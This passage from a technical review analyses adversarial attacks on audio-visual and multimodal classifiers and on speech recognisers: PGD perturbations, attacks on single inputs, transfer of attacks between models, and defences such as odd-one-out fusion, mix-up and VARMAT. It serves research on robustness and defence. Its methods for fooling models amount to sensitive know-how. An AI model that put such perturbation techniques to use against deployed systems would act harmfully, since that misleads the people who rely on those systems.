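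| Middle, first version | 0.41 | 0.19 | 54% |
| Middle, second version | 0.44 | 0.21 | 52% |
| Late | 0.44 | 0.27 | 39% |

Li and colleagues concluded that a model is more robust the later it combines its inputs. But the attack left the video unchanged, and that might explain most of the pattern without reference to robust or non-robust features.

*What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (Wang, Tran and Feiszli, 2019) gives a rough idea of how well video alone works on AudioSet. Its video-only model had an mAP of 0.188, its audio-only model 0.324 and a simple fused model 0.402. The two middle versions in the table scored 0.19 and 0.21 under attack, which is about what we would expect if the attack had made the sound useless and the model had relied on the video alone.

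Late fusion did better, at 0.27. Some useful information in the sound may have survived, but this version also had extra transformer layers just for the video, so its video branch may simply be better than the one Wang, Tran and Feiszli trained. The late-fusion model was also the largest of the four. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found a similar advantage for late fusion on other tasks, and suggested that it keeps the attacked input from affecting how the model processes the clean ones.

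The early-fusion model's score of 0.07 needs a different explanation, because it is far below what a model can achieve from video alone. An audio-only version of the network scored 0.104 under an attack of the same size. The early-fusion model therefore did worse with clean video than a model with no video, so the attack must have disrupted its use of the video as well as the sound. The model may have relied on joint features that a change in the sound can reverse, or it may have handled unfamiliar sound badly in a way specific to that trained network.

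Li and colleagues did not report how each fused model scores on clips whose sound has been swapped for that of another clip. This simple control would have helped to separate these effects. The score would measure how well the model does without useful sound, and any further loss under attack would come from the perturbation itself.

The design of the audio network also matters about as much as the stage of fusion. An audio-only ResNet fell from 0.352 to 0.214, a loss of 39%, the same as for late fusion. The audio-only version of Li and colleagues' own network lost 73%. They suspected that the ResNet's shortcut connections obscure the gradient that PGD follows. If so, the ResNet may be harder to attack with PGD without being more robust than the others, and the same could be true of some of the fused models.

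### Attacks on separate frequency bands

The 2020 paper's claim about non-robust features comes from a different experiment, on the audio-only network. Li and colleagues confined the perturbation to part of the spectrogram's 64 frequency bands and measured the mAP:

| Bands the attack could change | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| All 64 | 0.262 | 0.104 |
| Lowest 20 | 0.192 | 0.077 |
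| Middle 20 | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| Highest 24 | 0.266 | 0.121 |

Attacks on the lowest frequency bands did the most damage. Li and colleagues inferred that low-frequency features contribute more to the network's accuracy but are not robust. From this they argued that SpecAugment, a training method that blanks out parts of the spectrogram, succeeds because blanking out non-robust bands forces a model to learn more robust features. They did not attack a model trained with SpecAugment.

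The experiment measured how much an attack harms performance, but not how useful each band is on clean data. Li and colleagues could have removed the low bands at test time, or trained a network on those bands alone, to measure how much information they carry. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the attack succeeds because the network gives these bands too much weight, as in the earlier illustration where a badly trained model relied on pure noise. A frequency band is also a region of the input rather than a feature, so it can contain both robust and fragile patterns.

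The ranking of the bands also depends on the norm. When Li and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget instead, attacks on different bands reduced accuracy by similar amounts. They attributed this to the ℓ∞ attack being too strong to show a difference.

A more serious problem is that the restricted attack lowered mAP more than the unrestricted one. An attacker who may change all 64 bands can also change only the lowest 20, so the best unrestricted attack should be at least as damaging. But at ε = 0.1, the unrestricted attack reduced mAP only to 0.262, while the attack on the lowest bands reduced it to 0.192. PGD raises the loss and does not target mAP directly, so a small gap would be possible, but this one is more than half as large as the drop caused by the unrestricted attack. The restricted attack also lowered mAP more at ε = 0.3.

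The number of steps is a likely cause. Li and colleagues used steps of size 0.01 and ran ε/α of them, so ten steps for a budget of 0.1. Ten such steps use the whole budget only if they all point in the same direction. If five went one way and five at a right angle to it, the perturbation would have a size of

√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07

and the search would stop with almost 30% of the budget unused. Confining the attack to one band leaves fewer directions to turn in, which may be why those attacks got further.

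The fusion experiment used the unrestricted attack, so its robustness figures are probably too high as well. The gap of 0.20 between early and late fusion is large enough that it might well remain under a better attack. The gap of 0.02 between the two middle versions is too small to mean much.

Li and colleagues also confined the attack to the first or second half of each clip. These attacks were weaker than the unrestricted one, as expected, and the results for the two halves were almost the same.

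### Which sounds survive

The effect of the attack varied greatly between classes. With a budget of 0.1, the audio-only network's score for change ringing (church bells rung in sequence) fell from 0.865 to 0.002. Its score for speech fell only from 0.765 to 0.605, and its score for a pure sine wave barely changed, from 0.422 to 0.416. Li and colleagues suggested that simple, well-defined sounds and classes with more training data are relatively robust.

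The way average precision works may explain part of this. If a model ranks clips at random, its average precision for a class roughly equals the share of clips in that class. Average precision for a sound present in 30% of clips cannot easily fall below 0.3, while for a sound present in 0.3% of clips it can fall to 0.003. Common classes such as speech and music therefore have a higher floor, whatever features the network uses for them.

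The explanation based on simple sounds has exceptions. Mains hum, the steady buzz of electrical equipment, is a very simple sound, but its score fell from 0.241 to 0.004.

### Attacks on the sound, the video or both

In 2022, Li and colleagues attacked each input of a middle-fusion model separately and then both together. They used an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and 20 rounds of PGD. The paper calls the perturbations universal, but its formula chooses a new one for each clip, so it isn't clear which kind the results describe. They also ran the experiment on a version of Kinetics-Sounds with 34 classes:

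| Inputs attacked | AudioSet mAP, audio-only model | AudioSet mAP, fused model | Kinetics-Sounds accuracy, fused model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.427 | 86.5% |
| Sound | 0.183 | 0.310 | 85.6% |
| Video | – | 0.339 | 6.6% |
| Both | – | 0.182 | 5.0% |

On AudioSet, clean video partly protected the fused model from the audio attack. Its mAP under attack was 0.310, compared with 0.183 for the audio-only model. Wang, Tran and Feiszli's video-only model scored only 0.188, so the fused model was probably still getting useful information from the attacked sound.

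With clean sound and attacked video, the fused model scored 0.339, lower than the audio-only model's 0.383 on clean sound. If the attack had only removed the information in the video, and the fused model could classify from sound alone, we would expect a score near 0.383. The attacked video may therefore have misled the model. Non-robust features would have this effect, because an attack can make them point to the wrong label, but so would an adversarial bug in the video encoder. Alternatively, the fused model may never have learned to classify from sound alone.

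When the attacker changed both inputs, the fused model's mAP was 0.182, almost the same as the attacked audio-only model's. Adding video improved the clean score but gave no protection against an attacker who could also change the video. The joint attack lowered mAP by 0.245, more than the sum of the drops from the separate attacks (0.117 and 0.088), even though its total budget seems to be no larger under the formula.

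On Kinetics-Sounds, the audio attack had almost no effect, while the video attack reduced accuracy to 6.6%, not far above the 3% expected from guessing. The fused model's mAP under the video attack was still 0.541, so the correct class often remained near the top of its ranking. Li and colleagues note that sound alone gave low accuracy on this dataset. The model therefore had little to gain from using the sound. Attacking an input that a model barely uses can't do much harm, so the 85.6% in the table is not evidence that the features in the sound are robust.

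The results on the two datasets show that an attack on one input can badly damage a fused model's performance, and that which input is more vulnerable depends on the data. This finding is broader than Li and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a single clip. It fits the idea that attacks do the most damage through the input a model relies on most. However, a model can rely on an input without relying on its non-robust features. For example, a network could depend heavily on robust video features while also having bugs in its video encoder.

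The dataset doesn't fully determine which input is weak, either. Yang, Wei and colleagues' Kinetics-Sounds model, discussed earlier, was more vulnerable through the sound. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* also found, like Li and colleagues, that the video matters more. Blanking out part of the video in each clip lowered the model's accuracy by about 12 percentage points more than blanking out the same share of the sound. The encoders, the training and the relative size of the budgets probably all play a part.

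### Density and convexity

In 2022, Li and colleagues proposed two measures to explain why some classes are more robust than others. Both use the d numbers that an encoder produces for each clip, which are the clip's coordinates in a d-dimensional space.

The first measure is the density of a class near its outer edge:

1. Average the points of all n clips in the class to find its centre.
2. Find R, the distance from the centre to the farthest clip.
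3. Find R_τ, the distance that contains the closest share τ of the clips, such as 80%.
4. Divide the number of clips between the two distances by the difference between the logarithms of the two balls' volumes.

Written as a formula, with V for the volume of a ball, this is

density = (1 − τ) · n / ( log V(R) − log V(R_τ) )

Li and colleagues expected denser classes to be more robust. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is a constant times R to the power d, so the constant cancels when we subtract the logarithms:

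density = (1 − τ) · n / ( d · log(R / R_τ) )

(The paper prints the power as 2 instead of d, which changes the scale but not the cancellation.) The density is therefore proportional to the number of clips in the class. If d is 100, τ is 0.8 and R is 1.5 times R_τ, a class with 1,000 clips has a density of about 4.9, and a class with the same shape but 10,000 clips has a density of about 49. A link between density and robustness may therefore only repeat the 2020 observation that attacks affect classes with more training data less.

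The second measure, convexity, tests whether points between two members of a class also belong to the class. Li and colleagues picked 2,000 random points on straight lines between pairs of clips in the same class, and counted how many the classifier assigned to that class:

convexity = points assigned to the class / 2,000

If the classifier assigns 1,500 of the points to the class, the convexity is 0.75.

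High convexity does not guarantee robustness. If a class occupies a long, flat slab 0.02 thick, every point between two members is also inside the slab, so the convexity is 1, but no member is more than 0.01 from the boundary. The measure also describes the encoder's output, which may change a lot when the sound changes only slightly.

Li and colleagues plotted each AudioSet class's convexity against the share of its score it lost under attack. More convex classes tended to lose less, but they give no correlation coefficient. They also report that simple sounds such as sirens, bells and crying children were more robust than complex ones such as traffic. This is hard to reconcile with their 2020 results, in which change ringing, a form of bell ringing, lost nearly all of its score and civil defence sirens fell from 0.851 to 0.043. Both studies used an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, so patterns in individual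 classes may depend on details of the network or the attack.

### Mix-up and adversarial training

The two measures led to a defence. Mix-up is a training method that blends pairs of examples, and Li and colleagues applied it to both inputs and the label. For clips i and j from different classes, and a blending weight α between 0 and 1, the new training example is

sound = α · soundᵢ + (1 − α) · soundⱼ

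video = α · videoᵢ + (1 − α) · videoⱼ

label = α · labelᵢ + (1 − α) · labelⱼ

With α = 0.7, for example, the model might train on a clip that is 70% siren and 30% pig, with a label in the same proportions. Li and colleagues blended only classes with a convexity below 0.5 and a density above 8, aiming to smooth the boundaries between these classes. Blending avoids running an attack at every training step.

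They compared mix-up with a fast form of adversarial training on AudioSet:

| Training of the fused model | Clean mAP | mAP with both inputs attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.427 | 0.182 |
| Mix-up | 0.424 | 0.234 |
| Adversarial | 0.397 | 0.199 |

Mix-up raised the score under attack by 0.052 and barely lowered the score on clean clips. Adversarial training raised the score under attack by only 0.017 and lowered the clean score by 0.030. Based on these results, Li and colleagues described mix-up as an efficient alternative to adversarial training.

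In the same experiment, adversarial training did slightly better on another measure, the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clip with a given sound above one without it. Under attack, the AUC was 0.889 with ordinary training, 0.891 with mix-up and 0.900 with adversarial training. On Kinetics-Sounds, where the study has no adversarial-training result, mix-up raised accuracy under the joint attack from 5.0% to 15.2% but lowered the AUC from 0.824 to 0.623.

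If the result is correct, it would be hard to explain with the features account, because mix-up, unlike adversarial training, is not designed to discourage a model from using fragile features. Mix-up might instead remove bugs, much as sharpness-aware training did on images, or it might only make the gradient harder for PGD to follow, which twenty rounds of one attack cannot rule out.

A later test on Kinetics-Sounds suggests the opposite. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* introduces a stronger attack that also pushes the sound and video features apart and keeps the perturbation's effect consistent over time. Against this attack, methods with adversarial training did 10.9 percentage points better than methods without it, a group that included mix-up. That figure doesn't isolate mix-up, and this version of the dataset had 27 classes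 instead of 34. Even so, it suggests that the 2022 comparison used a weak attack, a weak form of adversarial training, or both. Nobody seems to have repeated either of Li and colleagues' studies on AudioSet itself.

### Transfer between audio-visual models

The same 2025 paper comes closer to testing a prediction of the features account, because it measures whether attacks transfer between models. The researchers built eight models from two kinds of visual encoder, two kinds of audio encoder and two ways of combining them. They attacked one model with the single-step fast gradient sign method, which succeeded on 78.3% of clips. The same attacked clips worked against the other seven models 31.7% of the time on average.

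This fits the prediction. But elsewhere in the paper the researchers define success as the target model's error rate on attacked clips, which would include clips the model gets wrong even without the attack. Many of the models also shared an encoder design, and shared flaws in that design could produce the same result. On a second dataset, of musical performances, the attacks transferred more easily between similar models. Transfer may also be weaker in larger systems. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found only limited transfer when they used a shared audio perturbation against models that answer questions about videos.

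On images, the strongest evidence for the features account came from training new networks on attacked pictures with the attacker's chosen labels. The perturbations in the 2020 AudioSet study could not support such an experiment. They were untargeted, so there is no chosen label to assign, and each attack added the same pattern to every clip. A new network could not use that pattern to distinguish clips of sirens from clips of dogs, and the image result depended on perturbations that carried class-specific information.

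## Attacks on one input of a fused model, and defences that compare inputs

Researchers have also attacked fused models that work on music, cooking videos, driving scenes, film reviews and memes, often changing only one input. These attacks usually succeed, and often do more damage through one input than through another. The model may use fragile features of the more vulnerable input, or it may depend too heavily on that input regardless of its features. The attacker's budget for that input may also have been larger in practice. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such differences to unequal weight or unequal robustness, but leaves out the attacker's budget.

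The experiments from 2021 to 2024 are now historical, since they used networks much smaller than current multimodal models. The others date from 2025.

### When an attacked input is worse than none

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, trained networks to recognise an event from six seconds of sound and one video frame. They used MIT-MUSIC (11 instruments), a 27-class version of Kinetics-Sounds, and AVE (28 kinds of event). The attack was ten-step PGD under an ℓ∞ limit. For AVE the budget was 0.06 on each input, or about 15 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The accuracies were:

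| Network and attack | MIT-MUSIC | Kinetics-Sounds | AVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused, no attack | 88.5% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Fused, sound attacked | 13.5% | 6.2% | 20.2% |
| Fused, frame attacked | 1.9% | 1.9% | 11.4% |
| Fused, both attacked | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Sound only, no attack | 59.6% | 36.0% | 29.9% |
| Frame only, no attack | 81.7% | 66.1% | 65.2% |

On MIT-MUSIC, a network given only the clean frame was right 81.7% of the time, while the fused network, given the same clean frame and attacked sound, was right only 13.5% of the time. Attacking the frame reduced accuracy to 1.9%, well below the 9% expected from guessing. The attack therefore steered the network towards wrong answers rather than just hiding the information in the frame.

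This network joins the sound features and frame features into one list and applies a single linear layer. Each class score is the sum of a sound part and a frame part, with no part that depends on both inputs together. An attack on one input can thus outweigh the clean input without exploiting any pattern in their combination.

Tian and Xu also compared five ways of fusing the features, attacking both inputs with the single-step fast gradient sign method. On MIT-MUSIC, joining the features into a list gave 15.4% accuracy, while adding them gave 3.9%. They suggested that more interaction between the inputs makes a model more vulnerable. But adding features and then applying a linear layer involves no more interaction than joining them does, and a version that does involve interaction, in which each input scales the other before the results are joined, scored 13.5%. The test set had only 104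 videos, so 15.4% and 3.9% correspond to 16 and 4 correct answers.

Their defence trains the network to make its sound and frame features less similar. At test time it also rebuilds each feature list from a few lists stored from clean training clips. The defence raised accuracy on MIT-MUSIC from 15.4% to 42.3% under the single-step attack on both inputs. When Yang, Wei and colleagues later tested it with PGD on both inputs, it raised accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds from 26.8% to 37.6%, but on UCF101, where the inputs were video frames and motion, it lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 24.3%.

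Tian and Xu also warned that a defence can look good by ignoring an input. One existing defence kept 81.7% accuracy when they attacked the sound, but its clean accuracy was only 83.7%, close to the accuracy from the frame alone. They therefore included clean accuracy in their overall score so that it penalises a model that ignores one input.

### One altered input against two clean ones

With three inputs, two clean ones might be expected to outvote the altered one. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

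- EPIC-Kitchens: recognise an action in first-person kitchen videos from frames, motion and sound.
- KITTI: find cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image and two depth maps, one from a laser scanner (lidar) and one from a stereo camera.
- MOSI: judge the sentiment of spoken film reviews from video, sound and text.

The ordinary models joined the features from three encoders before the final layers. Ten-step PGD changed one input at a time, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/256 for video frames and motion, 0.8 for sound, and 16/256 for every KITTI input. For text, the attacker could replace one word per sentence. The table gives accuracy for EPIC-Kitchens verbs and MOSI sentiment (positive or negative), and average precision for KITTI cars. The last column shows results for models trained without the attacked input, so the attack cannot affect them.

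| Task and attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Trained without that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, none | 59.0 | 61.5 | – |
| EPIC-Kitchens, frames | 0.1 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, motion | 0.2 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, sound | 0.1 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| KITTI, none | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| KITTI, camera | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| KITTI, lidar depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
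| KITTI, stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| MOSI, none | 79.8 | 82.0 | – |
| MOSI, sound | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| MOSI, video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| MOSI, text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Having redundant inputs did not protect the ordinary models. On KITTI, each input alone gave an average precision of at least 87 for cars, yet an attack on any one input reduced the fused model's score to below 15. Averaging the outputs of three separately trained models was no better, because a raw class score has no upper limit. If two models each score "wash" 3 points above "cut", and the model with the attacked input scores "cut" 10 points above "wash", then "cut" has the higher average.

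The attacker does not need to know how the model combines its inputs. Yang, Lin and colleagues placed a separate classifier on each encoder, attacked that classifier and gave the altered input to the fused model, whose verb accuracy was still at most 1.5%. Since the classifier and the fused model appear to share the encoder, this result suggests a weakness in the encoder. It does not show that separately trained encoders would learn the same fragile features.

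Changing one encoder's output directly, by up to 3 per value, also reduced verb accuracy to 0.3% or less, so the part of the model after the encoders is vulnerable too. It is unclear how large a change of 3 is for these features, so this result doesn't show whether a small change to the original input could have the same effect.

### Odd-one-out learning

Yang, Lin and colleagues' defence keeps the fragile encoders and trains the rest of the model to recognise and exclude an altered input. For k inputs, it works as follows:

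1. Train an ordinary fused model, then freeze its encoders.
2. Add a small odd-one-out network that receives all the encoders' features. It gives k + 1 probabilities: one for each input being altered, and one for nothing being altered.
3. Replace the fusion layer with k + 1 small networks. Each of the first k leaves out one input, and the last uses them all.
4. Add up these networks' outputs, weighting each by the matching probability.
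5. For every training example, run PGD on each input in turn against the whole current model. Train the new parts to name the altered input and still give the correct answer, and do the same for the clean example.

Written as a formula, the fused output is

z = Σᵢ oᵢ · eᵢ

where oᵢ is the probability that input i is altered and eᵢ is the output of the network that leaves it out. (The last term is the case where nothing is altered.) If the probabilities are 0.9 for altered sound and 0.1 for no alteration, the network that ignores the sound supplies 90% of the output.

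The defence recovered most of the lost performance and came within about eight points of the models that never received the attacked input. It depends on the odd-one-out network being right. When Yang, Lin and colleagues replaced that network with a random one, verb accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens fell to 0% under every attack.

On MOSI, though, the random version scored 74.5% under the sound attack, slightly better than the real version. Under the text attack it scored 63.0%, compared with 66.1% for the real one and 39.5% for ordinary fusion. Most of the gain on MOSI therefore seems to come from the rest of the training procedure.

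The defence assumes that the clean inputs share enough information to expose the altered one. The detection rates fit this assumption. The odd-one-out network recognised the altered input at least 93% of the time on KITTI, where the inputs are highly redundant, but only 73% to 89% of the time on EPIC-Kitchens, where they complement each other more. It also wrongly flagged about a third of clean EPIC-Kitchens clips.

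With only two inputs, disagreement alone cannot show which one has changed. Comparing inputs can also miss attacks on joint features. In the earlier illustration, where the label was the product of two independent signs, flipping the audio sign creates another normal pair, so a comparison has nothing to detect.

However, the network trains on features from attacked inputs, so it may learn to recognise those features as unusual by themselves, without comparing the inputs. Pairing a video with clean sound from a different clip would help to show whether it compares them, because the sound would disagree with the video but contain no perturbation. Yang, Lin and colleagues do not report this test.

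There is some evidence that strong attacks disturb the agreement between inputs. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* compared four attacks and found that the ones that transferred better also left sound and video features less similar. But an attacker who can change several inputs might make them agree on the same wrong answer. Yang, Lin and colleagues left attacks on several inputs to future work.

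The comparison with full adversarial training on MOSI is hard to interpret, because the adversarially trained model scored 61.2% on clean inputs but 74.4% when the audio was attacked. A worst-case attack cannot raise the score, since the attacker could leave the input unchanged. The attack used must therefore have been far from the worst case for that model.

### A penalty on sensitivity to each input

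Odd-one-out learning leaves the encoders fragile and tries to prevent the damage from affecting the final answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, instead train the model to be less sensitive to changes in any input. In their method, VARMAT, the attacker changes the encoded features, which are the numbers that represent the sound or video, rather than the recording itself.

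The budget for each input is a share λ of the size of its features:

ε_m = λ · ‖x_m‖

Here x_m is the feature vector for input m, and ‖x_m‖ is its ℓ2 norm. With λ = 0.2, an attacker can change each input's feature vector by 20% of its norm. Zhang and colleagues applied this attack to one input at a time on CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset with video, sound and text. They found clear differences in vulnerability between the inputs, with video the most vulnerable.

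To estimate vulnerability, they approximate the loss as a straight line around the clean features. A full-budget step along the gradient then raises the loss by about

λ · ‖∇L_m‖ · ‖x_m‖

where ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss with respect to input m's features. If one input has a gradient of size 2 and features of size 10, its vulnerability score is 20. A second input with a steeper gradient of 5 but features of size 1 scores only 5.

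Training then repeats four steps:

1. Encode the inputs and set a budget for each one.
2. Measure the size of the loss gradient for each input's clean features.
3. Make a quick, usually one-step, attack on all the features.
4. Update the model to lower the loss on the attacked features plus a penalty, β · Σ ‖∇L_m‖.

The most sensitive inputs contribute most to the penalty, so training acts most strongly on them. Zhang and colleagues left feature size out of the penalty because a model could reduce the full vulnerability score by shrinking its features, without becoming more robust.

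They added the penalty to four fast forms of adversarial training. On CMU-MOSEI, with λ = 0.5, PGD reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 77.9% to zero. One fast method kept accuracy at 55.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 68.5% with no loss of clean accuracy. This 12.7-point gain was the largest on that dataset. The largest gain on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, was 22.2 points. On AVMNIST, which combines images and sound, the largest was 11.2 points, but that model still had only 11.1% accuracy under PGD and lost more than five points of clean accuracy.

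These gains may overstate the benefit of the penalty. All the models were trained against attacks with λ = 0.01 but tested on attacks 20 to 50 times larger, so ordinary adversarial training could do little to prepare them. Models that were robust to changes in features were also not always robust to changes in the inputs. The CMU-MOSEI model with 68.5% robust accuracy was only 9.6% accurate when Zhang and colleagues attacked its inputs with λ = 0.1, while models trained with the other three methods were between 39% and 54% accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that these attacks could push inputs outside their natural range.

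VARMAT doesn't need the inputs to share information, so in principle it can protect joint features or a model with only two inputs. It assumes instead that a steep gradient is a sign of vulnerability, whether the gradient comes from a useful non-robust feature or a quirk of the trained network. The gradient also reflects how heavily the model relies on an input, so a high vulnerability score could mean strong reliance, fragile features or both.

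### Reliance, fragility and budgets

VARMAT's relative budget prevents the scale of the features from affecting comparisons between inputs. If a developer multiplies all the sound features by ten and adjusts the model to match, the allowed change also becomes ten times larger and the attack has the same effect. (The penalty does depend on scale, because the gradient becomes ten times smaller.) But the same percentage change can still be more serious for one feature than for another. If one feature varies between 99 and 101 and another between −1 and 1, a 20% change can exceed the whole range of the first, but not of the second.

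*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, gives a less informative comparison between images and text. It used CLIP to detect hate speech in Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset and measured F1, which balances missed hateful memes against false alarms. PGD reduced F1 from 75.0 to 62.34 when it changed the images and to 62.29 when it changed the text. The abstract concludes that images are the weaker side, although the two drops are nearly equal and it gives no budget for either attack.

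The retraining results don't show whether the image or text side is weaker either. With PGD applied to both inputs, F1 recovered to 71.8 after adversarial retraining of the image encoder alone, 70.8 after retraining the text encoder alone, and 71.4 after retraining both. All three scores are below the original 75.0, although the abstract claims complete recovery when both encoders are retrained.

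The most useful evidence comes from Yang, Wei and colleagues, who both attacked and removed the sound in the same Kinetics-Sounds models. Removing an input shows how much a model relies on it, while attacking it shows how much harm an altered version can do. The PGD budget was an ℓ2 change of 1.0 for every model:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Sound removed | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 23.0% | 11.0% |
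| Gradient blending | 70.4% | 43.0% | 15.7% |
| Adversarial | 65.6% | 26.2% | 36.9% |

Gradient blending adds separate training for each input so that the model learns to use all of them. Removing the sound then lowered performance by 27 points instead of 41, but attacking the sound still lowered it by about 54 points. Adversarial training, by contrast, barely reduced the model's reliance on the sound, but attacking the sound then lowered performance by 29 points instead of 53.

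Over-reliance therefore cannot fully explain why the attack on the sound worked. Unequal budgets cannot explain these differences either, because every attack changed the same input with the same budget. How the model responds to small changes in the sound matters separately from how much it depends on the sound. PGD may have missed stronger attacks on some of these models, but that would not explain why gradient blending gave so little protection.

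The same experiment does not show why the sound was weaker than the video. The video features may be more robust, or the same ℓ2 budget may have allowed a less serious change to the video.

These measurements also do not show whether the fragile response to sound comes from useful non-robust features or from adversarial bugs, because adversarial training penalises both.

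## Whether attacks transfer between models of speech, text and images

Transfer counts as evidence for the features account because separately trained models are more likely to learn the same fragile pattern from the data than to have the same adversarial bug. In tests on images, Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from perturbations made against a ResNet-50 were also the easiest to fool with them.

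Transfer is only indirect evidence that two models have learned the same predictive features. The attack may instead exploit a flaw they share because they have the same architecture, start from the same pretrained weights or discard the same information in preprocessing. If an attack fails to transfer, the models may have learned different features, or the attacker may have fitted the perturbation too closely to one of them. Speech recognition is useful for studying these explanations because researchers have varied the architecture, the pretraining and the attacker's goal.

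### Six factors in speech recognition

Targeted attacks on DeepSpeech2, a recogniser from the mid-2010s, do not transfer even to copies that differ only in their random seed, according to *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022). Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the reason. They first removed or changed parts of DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they did. They then built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for the spoken digits one to nine. It has three stages:

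1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames and reduce each to its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a hand-designed summary of the sound's spectrum.
2. Assign a character to each frame, using a network with a recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next.
3. Merge repeated characters, so that "ttwwoo" becomes "two".

They trained five copies with identical settings and attacked each one until it gave a chosen wrong digit with over 99% confidence. The other copies gave the same wrong digit 42% of the time on average. Abdullah and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time and retrained all five copies:

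| Change | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits instead of one | 4% |

The 4% transfer rate for four-digit sequences is about what we would expect if each digit still transferred as often as in the single-digit test. If each digit transfers independently 42% of the time, all four transfer 0.42⁴, or 3%, of the time. Guessing would produce the right sequence only once in 6,561 tries. The copies may therefore have shared just as many features in both tests, with the lower rate due to the attack having to get four digits right instead of one.

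The image result is weak evidence about images in general, because Abdullah and colleagues flattened each picture into one row of 16,384 values and passed it through a system designed for sound, which left neighbouring pixels far apart. They report transfer of about 100% for ordinary image models.

The five copies had the same architecture and training data, so none of these rates can show whether attacks transferred because of shared features or shared flaws. The attack also penalised large perturbations without setting a fixed limit on their size, so the rates aren't comparable with those from attacks that set one.

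Abdullah and colleagues predicted that real speech recognisers would remain resistant to transferred targeted attacks because they need large vocabularies and long outputs. Work published the same year found an important exception.

### Recognisers with self-supervised pretraining

Many newer speech recognisers start with self-supervised pretraining, in which they learn from recordings without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden parts of the sound. Developers then fine-tune them on transcribed speech. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that self-supervised pretraining makes targeted attacks much more likely to transfer.

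They altered 85 recordings of read English, each three to seven seconds long, so that recognisers would output a different sentence of similar length. They made the perturbations against two pretrained recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and used a third, Data2Vec, to decide which version of each perturbation to keep. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 30 decibels, where

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂² )

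for a recording x and a perturbation δ. At 30 decibels, the recording has 1,000 times the energy of the perturbation.

Their measure of targeted success is 1 minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, with a minimum of zero. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the reference sentence. A score of 50% therefore means that about half of the attacker's words came out right, not that half of the recordings produced the whole sentence. Untargeted success is the word error rate against the true sentence, up to 100%. The results for the 12 recognisers that played no part in making the attack were:

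| Recognisers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised pretraining on similar data | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two with self-supervised pretraining on mixed or different data | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–7.5% | 63–91% |

The last four recognisers rarely produced the attacker's words, but they still got most of the true words wrong, so the perturbations transferred to every model in some form. Louder perturbations, at 22 decibels, generally raised targeted success on the pretrained recognisers but lowered it on these four, so attack strength alone doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

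Because the recognisers in this comparison differ in many ways, Olivier and colleagues ran a more controlled test with wav2vec 2.0 models in two sizes, some pretrained and some trained only on transcribed speech. This time they measured success by the percentage of matching characters. Two unrelated sentences already score 15% to 20%, so only higher scores are evidence of a successful attack.

| Model used to make the attack | Model tested | Targeted success |
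|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 960 hours of fine-tuning | Separately pretrained | 25–47% |
| Pretrained, 960 hours of fine-tuning | Not pretrained | 7–11% |
| Not pretrained | Pretrained | 2–4% |
| Not pretrained | Not pretrained, other size | 19–23% |
| Pretrained, 1 or 10 hours of fine-tuning | Fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights | 53–81% |
| Pretrained, 1 or 10 hours of fine-tuning | Separately pretrained | 3–13% |

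Olivier and colleagues conclude that both the model used to make an attack and the model under test need self-supervised pretraining for the attack to transfer. The evidence is better for the model under test. Lower accuracy doesn't explain why the models without pretraining resisted attacks. Their word error rates on clean speech were 9% to 11%, but a pretrained model with 10 hours of fine-tuning had a similar rate of 11%, and attacks from the two larger pretrained models scored 43% on it.

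But when Olivier and colleagues made attacks with that 10-hour model, the success rate on separately pretrained models was at most 13%. Lower accuracy or less transcribed data might therefore explain much of why attacks made using models without pretraining don't transfer either.

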